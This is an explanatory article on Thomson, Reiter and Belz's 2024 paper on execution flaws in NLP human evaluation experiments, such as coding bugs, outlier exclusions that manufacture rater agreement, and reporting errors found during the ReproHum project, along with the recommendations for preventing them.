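# Thomson, Reiter and Belz on Common Flaws in Human Evaluation Experiments

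## How an attempt to repeat published experiments uncovered errors, 2022 to 2023

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024), a short paper by Craig Thomson, Ehud Reiter and Anya Belz in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, describes mistakes found while the three were preparing to repeat other researchers' published experiments. They had picked six experiments by a systematic procedure, and all six contained errors. The experiments came from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies systems for handling human language. All were human evaluations, in which people rate, compare or check a language system's output.

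### What a human evaluation is for

A program that turns basketball statistics into written reports might write that the L.A. Lakers beat the Miami Heat 109–106 on Friday, when the Heat actually scored 98 and the game was on Thursday. The sentence reads well but contains two errors. To find out how often a system makes such errors, researchers ask people to read its reports.

Puduppully and Lapata (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, compared game reports from their own system with reports from rival systems and human writers. In one experiment, 131 crowdworkers, who are paid for small tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, counted the facts that the game data supported and the facts that it contradicted. They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.44 for supported facts and 0.42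 for contradicted ones. In another experiment, raters compared pairs of reports on grammaticality and two other criteria. Three raters judged each comparison, for a total of 3,600 tasks.

Researchers use human evaluation because generated text has no formal specification to check it against, and many different reports of the same game would be acceptable. Human judgment "remains the gold standard", according to *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), a paper on validating automatic metrics. A metric is a program that scores a text, for instance by counting the words it shares with a human-written reference. Metrics are cheap and fast, and researchers decide whether to trust one by measuring how well its scores correlate with human scores. The correlations run from about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries to above 0.9 for some translation metrics, which their developers trained on human judgments.

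The newer practice of using a large language model (LLM) as the rater needs the same check. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of language-generation research from 2020 to 2025, found 433 papers that used both an LLM judge and human evaluators. Of these, 254 explicitly compared the two.

A mistake in the human scores can thus affect every metric validated against them. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that without knowing how reproducible human evaluations are, we cannot know how reliable they are, or how reliable the automatic scores based on them are.

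### ReproHum and its terms

ReproHum was a project to find out what makes some human evaluations more reproducible than others. Belz led it, with Reiter as co-investigator and Thomson as research assistant. Reiter works at the University of Aberdeen; Belz and Thomson listed affiliations with both Aberdeen and Dublin City University. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the project, and 20 partner laboratories took part. The plan was to run more than 50 coordinated reproductions of experiments from the previous ten years, and it did not include looking for errors.

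A reproduction is a new run of an earlier experiment to see whether it gives similar results. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) call an experiment repeatable if someone can run it again with an identical design, and an evaluation reproducible if it gives the same results, or supports the same findings, each time. Thomson and his co-authors later used more technical definitions from metrology, the science of measurement. In these, repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree when the experimenters keep the conditions the same, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the conditions differ, typically because the experimenters changed something on purpose. Agreement between the raters within one experiment is a separate measure. Researchers report it more often, but it does not show what would happen if the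 whole experiment were run again with other people.

Most of the mistakes the project found were execution flaws, which are errors in carrying out, analysing or reporting an experiment whose plan may be sound. A design flaw is a fault in the plan, such as a question that does not measure what it should. NLP researchers had written a lot about design but very little about execution, partly because readers trust reported results and seldom look at the code behind them.

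It is sometimes hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate decision. Thomson and colleagues mention an experiment in which the items were not shuffled among participants, although the files showed that someone had at least considered shuffling them. Without a plan recorded before the experiment, an outsider cannot tell which it was.

An execution flaw is also different from a failure to reproduce. Software bugs can persist even when results reproduce, as Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) note in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of four decades of writing on evaluation. And a faultless experiment may give different results when repeated because the raters are different.

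### From 177 papers to six experiments

In July 2022 the ReproHum team searched the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for papers containing both "human evaluation" and "participants". They limited the search to papers published from 2018 to 2022 at the ACL's main conference or in its journal, *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL), and each later step reduced the number of papers.

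| Stage | Papers | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 177 | not counted |
| Suitable for repetition | 116 | not counted |
| An author replied | 45 | not counted |
| The author supplied enough to continue | 20 | 28 |
| No details missing after further questions | 15 | 20 |
| Chosen for repetition | 5 | 6 |

The team first excluded 61 papers, most of which did not report a new human evaluation of system outputs. It then dropped studies that followed participants over time, relied on specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to evaluators.

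The remaining 116 were often unclear about basic facts. In 37 of them the team could not tell what kind of people had done the judging, and in 59 they could not tell how many. They estimated that an outsider could repeat fewer than 5% of the experiments from public information alone. To check that figure, Belz and colleagues drew 20 papers at random from a wider set of 631 and looked for the texts that participants had seen and the form they had filled in. They found both for one paper (5%). This is consistent with the first estimate, but the sample is too small to confirm it, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 25%.

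The team sent authors up to three emails, at least a week apart, the last from a professor. If they could find no working address for an author, they tried the next author on the paper. Authors replied for 45 of the 116 papers (39%). For 16 of these, the author could not send the texts or the interface. In eight more cases, the correspondence stopped, and the team set one paper aside because its task was too unlike the rest. The most common reason for having nothing to send was that the author, usually a graduate student at the time, had since left and had not kept the files. Some authors in commercial research groups could not share material for business reasons.

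Even the 20 helpful authors rarely supplied everything at once. The team had to ask more questions about 26 of the 28 experiments, often over several rounds, and eight experiments still had gaps. That left 20 experiments, from 15 of the 116 papers (13%), for which the team had the minimum needed to attempt a repetition.

From these 20 they chose six, seeking to balance three properties that earlier work suggested might affect reproducibility: the number of evaluators (up to five, or more than five), the difficulty of the judging task (low, medium or high), and whether the evaluators had training, expertise, both or neither. A full design would have needed all 18 combinations of these properties, but the 20 experiments were too unevenly spread to cover them, so the team balanced only the number of evaluators against each of the other two properties.

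### Why the project gave up exact repetition

The original plan had three rounds. In the first, two laboratories would each repeat an experiment with different evaluators but no other changes. If the results were close enough, the second round would vary either the number of evaluators or the difficulty of the task, and the third would vary both. If not, the laboratories would try again with more evaluators and an easier task.

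Repeating an experiment exactly makes sense only if the original is worth copying. As the team assembled scripts, forms and raw responses, they kept finding mistakes, including wrong figures in published papers and a randomisation step that did not work. Repeating an experiment with its mistakes meant spending money on results that nobody could safely interpret, but a corrected version would not strictly be a reproduction, and each experiment would need a different correction. The team also could not establish some details despite asking repeatedly, such as whether the order of items had been random or what instructions participants had received.

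Belz and colleagues considered other options. A pool three or four times larger would have multiplied the correspondence, which had already taken an inordinate amount of work. Accepting incomplete information would have made the studies hard to compare, because each paper lacked something different. New experiments might not have resembled those NLP researchers actually run. The team settled on a mixture in which they would choose a somewhat larger set of existing studies, standardise each one, correct it where necessary, and have it reproduced twice. They would then measure reproducibility between the two new runs, leaving out the original. Matching results would show that the standardised method is stable, but would give little evidence about whether the published result was right.

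Partner laboratories still ran the six experiments already chosen, two laboratories to each, and their experience supports the case for standardising first. Belz and Thomson (2023) report in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that some teams fixed the same flaw in different ways and so obtained different raw results. In one case, two corrected versions of a faulty analysis script gave different counts for the original experiment's data.

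For the next batch, the project stopped trying to settle every detail of the original experiments. Where something was unclear, the partner laboratories proposed a solution, the project team moderated it, and both laboratories used it. The project did not break with the originals as completely as the 2023 plan implied. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) still compared the new scores with the published ones.

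### What six out of six can show

In the May 2023 paper, Belz and her co-authors counted one of the six experiments as free of flaws, but added that they were "still discovering more". On 3 May, two days before the team was due to present the paper at a workshop, Reiter wrote in a blog post, *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, that a partner had recently found the remaining experiment to be flawed too.

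If the six experiments had been a random sample of all human evaluations in NLP, the chance of all six being flawed would be *p*⁶, where *p* is the share of all such evaluations that contain a flaw. This chance is 5% when *p* = 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.61, so the sample would show with 95% confidence that at least about 61% of evaluations contain a flaw. Without the late discovery, the count would have been five out of six and the lower bound only about 42%. The six experiments also came from five papers, and two experiments by the same authors may well share code and habits. Counting papers instead (five out of five) lowers the bound to 55%.

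The sample is much weaker evidence that nearly every experiment is flawed. If four in five experiments were flawed, a sample of six would still contain only flawed ones about a quarter of the time.

The six experiments were not chosen at random. Balancing the three properties probably did little harm, because the 20 candidates were already split 7, 7 and 6 by difficulty rating, and 12 had used five evaluators or fewer while 8 had used more. The bigger problem is that all 20 came from authors who had replied and still had their files. Without assumptions about the other papers, the result shows only that at least five of the 116 papers, just over 4%, contained a flawed experiment.

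Reiter thinks other experiments presumably contain errors at least as often as these six. He finds it plausible that researchers who are willing to discuss their work and share details care more about it than those who never reply, and the six experiments had appeared in two of the best venues in the field. Thomson and his co-authors make a milder claim, that it is unreasonable to assume fewer flaws where the files are unavailable.

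The milder claim is easier to accept. Authors who didn't reply may have been indifferent, but they may also have changed jobs and lost their files, which was the usual obstacle for those who did reply. Losing files has little to do with how carefully someone ran a study years earlier. The search covered only prestigious venues, so it can't show whether prestige made a difference.

How closely people look also affects what they find. Thomson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by J. B. Carlisle of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which identified flaws in 44% of the trials where individual patient data were available and in 2% of those where they were not. Carlisle was concerned with false data, which is more serious than most of what ReproHum found, so his percentages can't be applied to ReproHum's experiments. The contrast is still a good reason not to assume an experiment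 was sound because the paper shows no flaws. But close inspection also finds minor flaws. The count of six includes any experiment with at least one flaw, Reiter calls only some of the flaws serious, and Thomson and his co-authors acknowledge that such flaws perhaps occur in every researcher's work at some point. It is therefore quite believable that a high share of experiments are flawed, but showing that a high share of conclusions are wrong would need separate evidence.

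Confirming Reiter's argument would require files from the authors who did not reply, and nobody has those. A conference could solve this by requiring all authors to deposit raw responses and code on submission. Outsiders could then audit a random sample, using a list of flaws and their severity drawn up in advance. If every experiment in the sample were flawed, a sample of 29 would be enough to put the lower bound on the share of flawed experiments above 90%.

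An easier test would compare the rate of flaws between authors who replied to the first email and authors who replied only to the third. The late repliers are probably more like those who never replied, so a higher rate of flaws in their experiments would support Reiter's view. The test would need far more than six experiments, though, including some without flaws.

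## The errors catalogued in the 2024 paper

Thomson and colleagues counted 12 flaws in the six experiments. The table sorts them by type, using the numbers they gave the experiments.

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 4 | 2, 4 |
| Coding | 3 | 3, 6 |
| Inappropriate exclusion of evaluators or ratings | 3 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Response collection | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical | 1 | 4 |

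Experiments 5 and 6 came from the same paper. Thomson, Reiter and Belz also describe an inappropriate exclusion in a seventh experiment because it made a good illustration, although that experiment was not among those selected. They present most of the flaws as if they had occurred in evaluations of basketball reports, so that readers cannot identify the original papers.

The 2024 paper counts three coding errors but describes only two. An appendix to the May 2023 paper by Belz and colleagues lists six issues, some of which do not appear in the 2024 paper. Because both papers are anonymised, nobody outside the project can match the two lists.

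### Errors in code

One script miscounted the factual errors that a human annotator had marked. Thomson and colleagues use four annotations on two short game reports to show how this happened.

| Game | Sentence | Text | Correction | Type | After the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 106 | 98 | number | lost |
| A | 1 | Friday | Thursday | name | kept |
| A | 2 | 23 | 21 | number | kept |
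| B | 1 | Orlando Magic | Boston Celtics | name | kept |

The script stores each error's type in a Python dictionary, which holds one value per label. The label consists of the game and the sentence, so both errors in the first sentence of game A have the same label. When the script reaches "Friday", it overwrites the entry for "106" without warning. As a result, it records three errors instead of four, and one number error instead of two. Adding the position of the error's first word to the label fixes the problem.

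In effect, the faulty script counts sentences that contain an error, which favors systems that make several errors per sentence. Suppose two systems write ten sentences each. System X makes five errors, all in different sentences, while system Y makes eight, two in each of four sentences. The script reports five errors for X and four for Y, so Y appears more accurate even though it made more errors.

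A complete reversal like this can happen only if errors cluster in certain sentences. If errors fall on sentences at random, a system that averages one error per sentence loses about 37% of them to the bug, and a system that averages one per five sentences loses about 9%. The better system still scores better, but the difference shrinks from fivefold to about three and a half times. The bug would therefore mask a real difference more often than it would create a false one.

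Another coding error was in a command that prepared texts for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers were supposed to compare human-written texts with the outputs of a baseline and three other systems. The command loaded system 2's file instead of system 3's, so anyone who ran it would show workers system 2's texts twice, and system 3 would be scored on texts it had not produced.

But the researchers who ran that experiment told Thomson and his co-authors that the command had been correct at the time, and that they introduced the mistake later while documenting their code. If so, the mistake did not affect the published result, although it would mislead anyone repeating the experiment from the public files. This explanation does not quite fit the abstract, which gives "loading the wrong system outputs to evaluate" as its example of a coding error. Reiter, in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation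 Experiments*, a blog post about the paper, lists showing workers the wrong texts separately from having different code in the repository. So workers may really have seen the wrong texts in the coding error that the paper does not describe, or Reiter may have described a single case in two ways.

Thomson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from software engineering that code without rigorous quality checks has one or two defects per 100 lines, which would mean three to six in a 300-line analysis script. Many defects crash the program or make no difference to the results, but the dictionary bug is more dangerous because its output looks normal.

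### A confusing rating form

In experiment 1, evaluators had to rate each sentence of a text from 0 to 2 for fluency, coherence and informativeness. The form had one box per criterion for the whole text, so evaluators had to count the sentences and type that many scores into each box, separated by commas.

Some participants entered only two scores for a text with three sentences. An entry such as "2,0" doesn't show which sentence the participant skipped. A program that assigns scores from left to right will put at least one score on the wrong sentence unless the missing score is the last. Averaging over the whole text reduces the effect of the misalignment, but one score is still missing.

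Thomson, Reiter and Belz concede that a bad form is more a design flaw than an execution flaw, since it would make responses unreliable even if the rest of the experiment went to plan. They include it because it causes errors while the experiment is running. That seems reasonable, but it makes the catalogue slightly broader than its title suggests.

### Excluding evaluators and ratings

Thomson and colleagues object to researchers removing evaluators or ratings by rules they made up during the process, because a researcher who has seen the responses can, even unintentionally, choose a rule that favours the hoped-for result. They accept that researchers sometimes need to remove evaluators who click at random or make too many typing mistakes, and they do not count such behaviour as a flaw in the experiment.

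In one case, researchers excluded participants whose answers seemed too far from what the researchers expected, and recorded no procedure for deciding whom to exclude. If researchers expect their own system to do well, such a check will tend to remove the people who disliked it. The 2023 appendix describes an experiment in which researchers applied attention checks to only some participants. They barred those who failed from further work but kept their earlier ratings. The researchers could not say exactly what the checks had been.

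In another case, the final results used only the ratings of the participant whom the researchers considered most experienced. An expert's judgment may well be better than the average of several novices' judgments, but researchers who think so can choose the expert beforehand and report an experiment with one evaluator. If they choose afterwards, readers cannot tell whether they chose that participant for experience or for the ratings.

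In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) give an example of a rule that anyone could apply, which is to exclude any participant who gives the same score to all 36 texts they rate. They call this a weak criterion, but it leaves the researcher nothing to decide once the responses are in.

### How an outlier rule manufactures agreement

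The seventh experiment had four evaluators rate each item. The researchers dropped as outliers any ratings more than one median absolute deviation from the median. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of a set of values from their own median. Thomson and his co-authors discovered this filtering only when they tried to recreate the published figures from the raw ratings and got different numbers.

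In the paper's example, four evaluators rated a sentence 2, 2, 0 and 1 for fluency. The median is 1.5, and the ratings differ from it by 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The median of these distances (the MAD) is 0.5, so the rule keeps ratings from 1 to 2 and drops the 0. (The paper's table gives 0.75, which is the mean distance, but the rule drops the same rating either way.) For a second sentence, rated 2, 2, 0 and 0, the MAD is 1 and the rule keeps every rating. For a third, rated 1, 1, 2 and 0, the MAD is 0.5 and the rule keeps only the two 1s. Across the three sentences, it removes three of the 12 ratings.

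Krippendorff's alpha shows what this does to agreement. Its formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

In the version for numerical scales, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the set. For the 12 original ratings, *D*ₒ is 1.94 and *D*ₑ is 1.62, so alpha is about −0.20, slightly worse than chance. For the nine remaining ratings, *D*ₒ is 1.41 and *D*ₑ is 1.39, so alpha rises to about −0.01. The evaluators still agree no better than chance, but three sentences are too few to show how much effect the rule can have.

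Thomson and colleagues do not work out the general case, but simple counting is enough. Suppose four evaluators click at random on the scale from 0 to 2. There are 81 equally likely sets of four ratings, and over many items alpha comes to 0, as it should. The one-MAD rule discards 22% of the ratings, which lowers *D*ₒ from 1.33 to 0.57 but *D*ₑ only from 1.33 to 1.21, so alpha rises to 0.53. The random evaluators now appear to agree more than Puduppully and Lapata's crowdworkers did on supported facts (0.44).

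Thomson and colleagues call a cutoff of three MADs standard practice, and it would have removed none of the 12 ratings in their example. But it does not solve the problem, because whenever three of the four evaluators give the same rating, the MAD is zero and the rule drops the fourth rating whatever the multiplier. This happens in 24 of the 81 sets and raises alpha from 0 to 0.16. With three evaluators, the two cutoffs give identical results because both drop the third rating whenever the other two match.

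| Random evaluators per item | Alpha with all ratings | Alpha after three-MAD rule | Alpha after one-MAD rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Small groups like these are normal in NLP. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, manually checked 284 recent papers on generating longer texts and found that three was the most common number of evaluators. Thomson and his co-authors remark that looking for outliers among four numbers arguably makes no sense, and the calculation supports this.

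The cutoff is also less settled than "standard practice" implies. Thomson and colleagues cite a 2013 article for a cutoff of 3, but that article suggested 2.5, according to the documentation for easystats, a collection of packages for the statistical language R. The article's lead author moved to 3 in a 2019 article, and easystats uses about 3.29. Any of these may be defensible, but a researcher who chooses after looking at the data can pick whichever cutoff gives the most convenient result.

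Excluding ratings can distort the comparison between systems as well as the agreement. Suppose a text by one system gets ratings of 0, 0, 1 and 2, and a text by another gets 0, 1, 2 and 2. The means are 0.75 and 1.25. The one-MAD rule drops the 2 from the first set and the 0 from the second. The means become 0.33 and 1.67, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.33.

A similar problem arises in psychology, where *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2022) showed that removing outliers separately within each experimental condition leads to too many false positives, meaning differences that do not exist. In an NLP evaluation the conditions are usually the systems, so a rule that works on one system's text at a time trims each system's ratings around their own centre, the practice André warns against. André proposed looking for outliers across all conditions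 together, but Karch (2023) found that even this almost always biases the estimates and makes confidence intervals invalid.

Bakker and Wicherts (2014), however, in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research*, found no sign that articles which removed outliers had weaker evidence or more errors than articles which reported no removals. But in 41% of the articles that reported no removals, the sample size did not match the statistics. Some of these researchers had probably excluded data without mentioning it, which may make the comparison less reliable.

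Readers of NLP papers face the same difficulty. Only 6% of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed mentioned filtering out poor responses at all. Thomson and Belz looked at 20 papers whose authors had shared material for reproduction, and for 13 of them could not tell whether anyone had excluded responses. Where researchers did exclude responses, none of the papers recorded how.

### Wrong numbers and exposed identities

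Reporting errors were the most common type in the tally. One paper reported 50 items for each of two modes, when the researchers had selected only 25 for each. Halving a sample makes the standard error of a mean about 1.4 times as large, so the results were less precise than readers would have assumed. In another paper, a system's percentage score differed between the text and a figure. In a third case, the researchers found their own mistake after the ReproHum team contacted them.

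Belz and colleagues also mention a paper with wrong figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, but they don't say whether the ranking of the systems changed. Another paper reported that its evaluators had done equal amounts of work, but the files showed very different amounts. An uneven split can distort the results. If one of five evaluators does 60% of the ratings, the average largely reflects that person's taste. If that person is also strict and mostly rates one system, that system gets a low score by chance.

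Careful authors make such slips too. Thomson and Belz write that six papers excluded responses, but their table marks only five. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion, since none of these papers recorded the procedure.

The only ethical flaw was publishing workers' Mechanical Turk identifiers. These 14-character codes are not anonymous, and publishing them may break the conditions on which an ethics board approved the study. The flaw harms the workers but does not affect whether the results are correct.

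### A shuffle that did not happen

The 2023 appendix describes an experiment whose authors said they had meant to randomise the order of the items but applied the randomisation wrongly. Because they meant to randomise, this is clearly an execution flaw. It may be the same experiment that the 2024 paper mentions as missing a shuffle, although that paper doesn't say whether one was intended.

The order of items matters because evaluators get tired, become stricter or more lenient with practice, and compare each text with the one before. If everyone rates system X's texts first and system Y's last, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the systems or the order. If the systems' texts are already well mixed in the file, failing to shuffle them may do very little harm. Neither paper reports the order in which evaluators saw the texts.

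### Which flaws could have changed a conclusion

Thomson and colleagues do not say which of the 12 flaws, if any, would change a published conclusion. Belz and colleagues had written that any conclusions from some of the flawed experiments would be "unsafe", which does not necessarily mean wrong, but they did not say how many experiments or which ones.

Going by the tally alone, experiments 1, 5 and 6 give the most reason to doubt the results, since all three involved inappropriate exclusions and experiment 6 also had two coding errors. Experiments 2 and 4 had only reporting and ethical flaws, so their ratings may be sound and a corrected table might be enough. Experiment 3 had a single coding error. If this was the command that the researchers broke after the experiment, the team found nothing wrong with how experiment 3 was run, and the count is six out of six only if it includes a mistake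 in the public code.

A paper that seriously overstates its agreement score (alpha) misleads readers about how consistent its evaluators were, but its ranking of the systems may still be right. Thomson and Belz tested their analysis code on artificial ratings for three systems. Random ratings gave an alpha of 0.01 and no significant difference between the systems. Ratings scattered around a different average for each system gave an alpha of only 0.40, but the difference between the systems was unmistakable.

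Reiter is more pessimistic. He cites Carlisle, who judged 1% of medical trial papers worthless from reading them alone, but 26% when he also had the detailed data. Reiter suspects that people who looked carefully at code and data in NLP would find at least as high a proportion of fatally flawed experiments. Among six experiments, 26% would be one or two, which is compatible with the tally, but he does not say which ones he would call fatally flawed.

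Anyone with the raw data could check whether some of the flaws changed which system won, by correcting the counting script, restoring the excluded ratings and recomputing the tables. That would not work for the rating form or the missing shuffle, because the scores that evaluators left out, or would have given in a different order, were never collected.

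## The recommendations and their reception, 2024 to 2026

Thomson and colleagues end their paper with eight recommendations and a warning that no "magic bullets" will prevent every flaw. They give no figures for the costs, so the last column of the table is a rough estimate for a team of two or three people.

| Recommendation | Flaw it could have caught | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test the items before the experiment | System 2's texts loaded twice | A few lines of code |
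| Have a second researcher check the code | The script that lost error annotations | Several hours of a colleague's time |
| Use forms that accept only valid answers | Two scores entered for three sentences | Little, with an ordinary survey tool |
| Run a pilot | The rating form and some coding errors | A few days and some payments |
| Pre-register, and avoid ad hoc changes | Exclusion rules made up during the process | A day or so of planning |
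| Generate tables automatically and double-check files | Mismatched results, exposed worker identifiers | A few hours |
| Share anonymised raw responses and code | The one-MAD outlier rule | Time to clean and anonymise files |
| Discuss and correct papers after publication | Whatever everyone missed | Little for authors, staff time for journals |

For the second recommendation, the colleague can either read the code or write a second version and compare the results. Writing a second version takes longer but is better at exposing silent bugs. Someone reading the error-counting script would have to notice that two errors could share a label, whereas two independent scripts would return different counts, three and four. A doctoral student working alone may have no colleague to do either.

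Generating tables with a script prevents copying mistakes, but it would not have corrected the paper that claimed 50 items per mode instead of 25, unless the script had also supplied that number in the text.

Pre-registration, or recording the full plan before collecting data, helps only if the plan is detailed. It is routine in medicine. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) examined 209 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found that 93% were pre-registered, but only 5% had an adequately registered analysis plan. An NLP team that registered only its rating criteria and number of evaluators could still invent an outlier rule later. The plan has to include the rule for dropping ratings, preferably as code.

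### What reviewers can see

In his January 2024 blog post about the paper, Reiter argued that reviewers in NLP do not detect errors like these, and he went through them by type:

- **Code.** Reviewers usually have no access to the code, and would need far more time than they now spend to find such bugs.
- **Rating forms.** Few papers describe the form well enough to judge it, and the best check is to run it.
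- **Exclusions.** A reviewer could object to a bad rule, but authors often omit the details or bury them.
- **Reporting.** Checking the numbers takes the data files, and reviewers who get them rarely have time to work through them.
- **Ethics.** Many venues now insist on ethical information, which makes checking easier, but submissions often don't say exactly who could see personal data.

He is mostly right, but he overstates the point about reporting when he says such errors are impossible to detect without detailed data. One of the ReproHum papers gave different percentages for the same system in its text and in a figure, which a reviewer could have spotted from the paper alone.

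Reiter adds that if fixing these problems takes time and does not improve the chance of acceptance, some researchers will not bother. He expects little from the big conferences, which have too many papers and too little time. Journals such as *Computational Linguistics* and TACL could instead ask specialists to check the interface, statistics and ethics of a submission, much as medical journals often send papers to a statistician.

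A specialist who receives only the paper would face most of the same obstacles, so the proposal depends on authors sharing their files. Both Reiter and the 2024 paper cite Carlisle's study of medical trials to show how much difference the files make.

### Does the medical comparison hold?

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle, an editor of *Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had spreadsheets of each patient's measurements for 153 of the trials, and found false data in 67 of these (44%). For the other 373 he had only the manuscript and supporting documents, and he found false data in six (2%). He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data would, in his view, have justified retraction. Reiter's figures of 26% with the spreadsheets and 1% without them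 count only the zombies.

Carlisle's percentages with and without the data come from different trials, so they could differ simply because he asked for data from the worse ones. Reiter's wording, however, suggests that Carlisle read the same papers both ways.

Until March 2019 he requested spreadsheets only when something looked wrong, such as improbable averages or text copied from another paper. He obtained 16 of the 153 spreadsheets this way, and eight of them contained false data. The journal then began asking routinely for data from seven countries that submitted many trials: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. According to Bramley and colleagues, it also asked for data from every trial it had provisionally accepted. Without the early cases, 59 of 137 trials (43%) had false data, so suspicion of individual trials explains almost none of the overall rate of 44%.

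The choice of countries matters more, but only for the worst cases. The counts below are sums from Carlisle's country table, in which 68 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets had false data. He reports 67 in his text.

| Trials with spreadsheets | Number | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the seven countries | 121 | 55 (45%) | 39 (32%) |
| From elsewhere | 32 | 13 (41%) | 1 (3%) |

False data of some kind was about equally common in both groups, but almost all the zombies came from the seven countries. Carlisle's judging may explain part of that gap. He knew where each trial came from and was more willing to condemn authors who had submitted a zombie before. He wondered himself whether this had magnified any bias against Chinese and Egyptian submissions.

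Comparing all submissions before and after the journal changed its policy is a fairer test of what the data add, because it does not depend on which trials Carlisle picked. He found false data in 4% of submissions before March 2019 and in 29% afterwards, when he had spreadsheets for about two thirds of them. This roughly sevenfold rise is large, though well short of the twentyfold difference between 2% and 44%. It could partly reflect worse submissions or Carlisle getting better at spotting false data, but the date of submission made no detectable difference once he accounted for whether he had a spreadsheet.

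The study supports the 2024 paper's general claim that people who see more data find more flaws. It gives much less support to Reiter's guess that at least 26% of NLP experiments are fatally flawed, because that figure depends heavily on which countries the journal asked and on one editor's judgment.

A later study at the same journal avoided the problem of suspicion. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, the editors requested patient data and code for trials they sent to review. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reports that authors supplied the data for 59 of the 68 trials he analysed (87%). For six of the 68 (9%), the authors responded by reporting their own errors and asking to correct them. Bramley did not check the data, so this count includes only errors that the authors noticed and admitted.

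The result is encouraging for NLP journals. ReproHum obtained enough information for only 13% of the papers it pursued, but it contacted researchers after publication. Authors awaiting a decision have a reason to reply and still have their files to hand. Requesting those files can also expose errors before any reviewer opens them.

Finding the remaining errors would take substantial work. Carlisle had edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal had published it, but he recognised it as a zombie only after spending more than 24 hours on its spreadsheet. Most NLP evaluations would be quicker to check, since a journal assistant could run the authors' script on the raw ratings and see whether it reproduces the published tables. That would expose a misreported score or an undisclosed exclusion, but not a bug in the script.

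### Few corrections and no names

TACL's editorial assistant told Thomson and colleagues that between 2013 and 2022 the journal published only one erratum for an experimental flaw, a reporting error. The ACL's online archive carried only the uncorrected paper, with no notice attached. Every experiment that ReproHum examined closely had a flaw, so TACL probably published only one such erratum because hardly anyone looks for errors or reports them.

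In their 2024 paper, Thomson, Reiter and Belz call for standard ways to report and correct errors after publication. In medicine, good journals attach discussion forums to their papers and expect authors to answer. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lets readers comment on its papers, but nobody monitors the comments after publication.

Thomson, Reiter and Belz do not name the papers in which they found errors. They explain that naming a few people would suggest that only those people make such mistakes. When they asked the authors concerned about being cited, three were happy to be, two were not and one did not mind. Naming only those who were willing would have helped readers identify the others. The researchers also thought it unfair to criticise people who had helped them, and feared that doing so would discourage others from cooperating.

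These are good reasons, especially the last. A project that depends on volunteers needs to avoid punishing them, and the authors who never replied would have escaped criticism. But readers who cite one of the flawed results, or use its ratings to validate a metric, have no way of knowing that it needs correcting.

The original authors could remove much of this drawback by publishing their own corrections, which need not mention ReproHum. The 2024 paper does not report whether any of them did. Errata are so rare that a new one from either venue would attract attention and might reveal that the corrected paper was in the sample. If corrections were routine, they would carry less stigma and be less likely to identify papers in the sample.

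### Automated experiments and a standard datasheet

Two of the three authors went on to develop tools for the problems they had found. In September 2024, Thomson and Belz proposed that researchers automate as much of a human evaluation as they can. Their method divides an experiment into steps, each of which takes in one or more files and produces others:

1. Select the texts for evaluation from the systems' inputs and outputs.
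2. Divide them into lists, one for each participant.
3. Present the lists and collect the responses.
4. Exclude responses according to a rule already written as code, and send any gaps to new participants.
5. Compute the results, run the statistical tests and generate the tables.

The team writes all of this before anyone rates a text. A person may still need to present the texts, following written instructions. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, provided they label the extra analysis as such and do not change the original code.

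The worked example evaluates three sources of text, one of them human, on descriptions of airports, buildings and cities. Each description expresses one to four facts, which makes 12 combinations of topic and length. Each combination has 15 inputs, and each input has three texts, for a total of 540 texts. Six people rate each text, giving 3,240 judgments. Each participant rates 36 texts, so the experiment needs 90 participants.

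Before recruiting participants, the team runs the whole analysis on invented ratings for which it roughly knows the correct result. For instance, agreement should be perfect if each system always gets the same score, and it was. This check could have exposed several of the ReproHum errors. Running the counting script on an invented file with four annotated errors would have shown that it found only three. Applying the one-MAD rule to random ratings would have shown that it reports agreement where there is none.

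Thomson and Belz did not run their example with real participants, so it shows that the method is workable but not that teams using it make fewer mistakes. Automation will also repeat any bug the rehearsal misses. Its clearest benefit is that researchers cannot quietly change a rule after seeing the responses.

It would also leave a record, which is often missing even when researchers are willing to share. Thomson and Belz checked the shared files of 20 papers. Twelve included the participants' responses, and only four of those 12 also included the code that computed the results.

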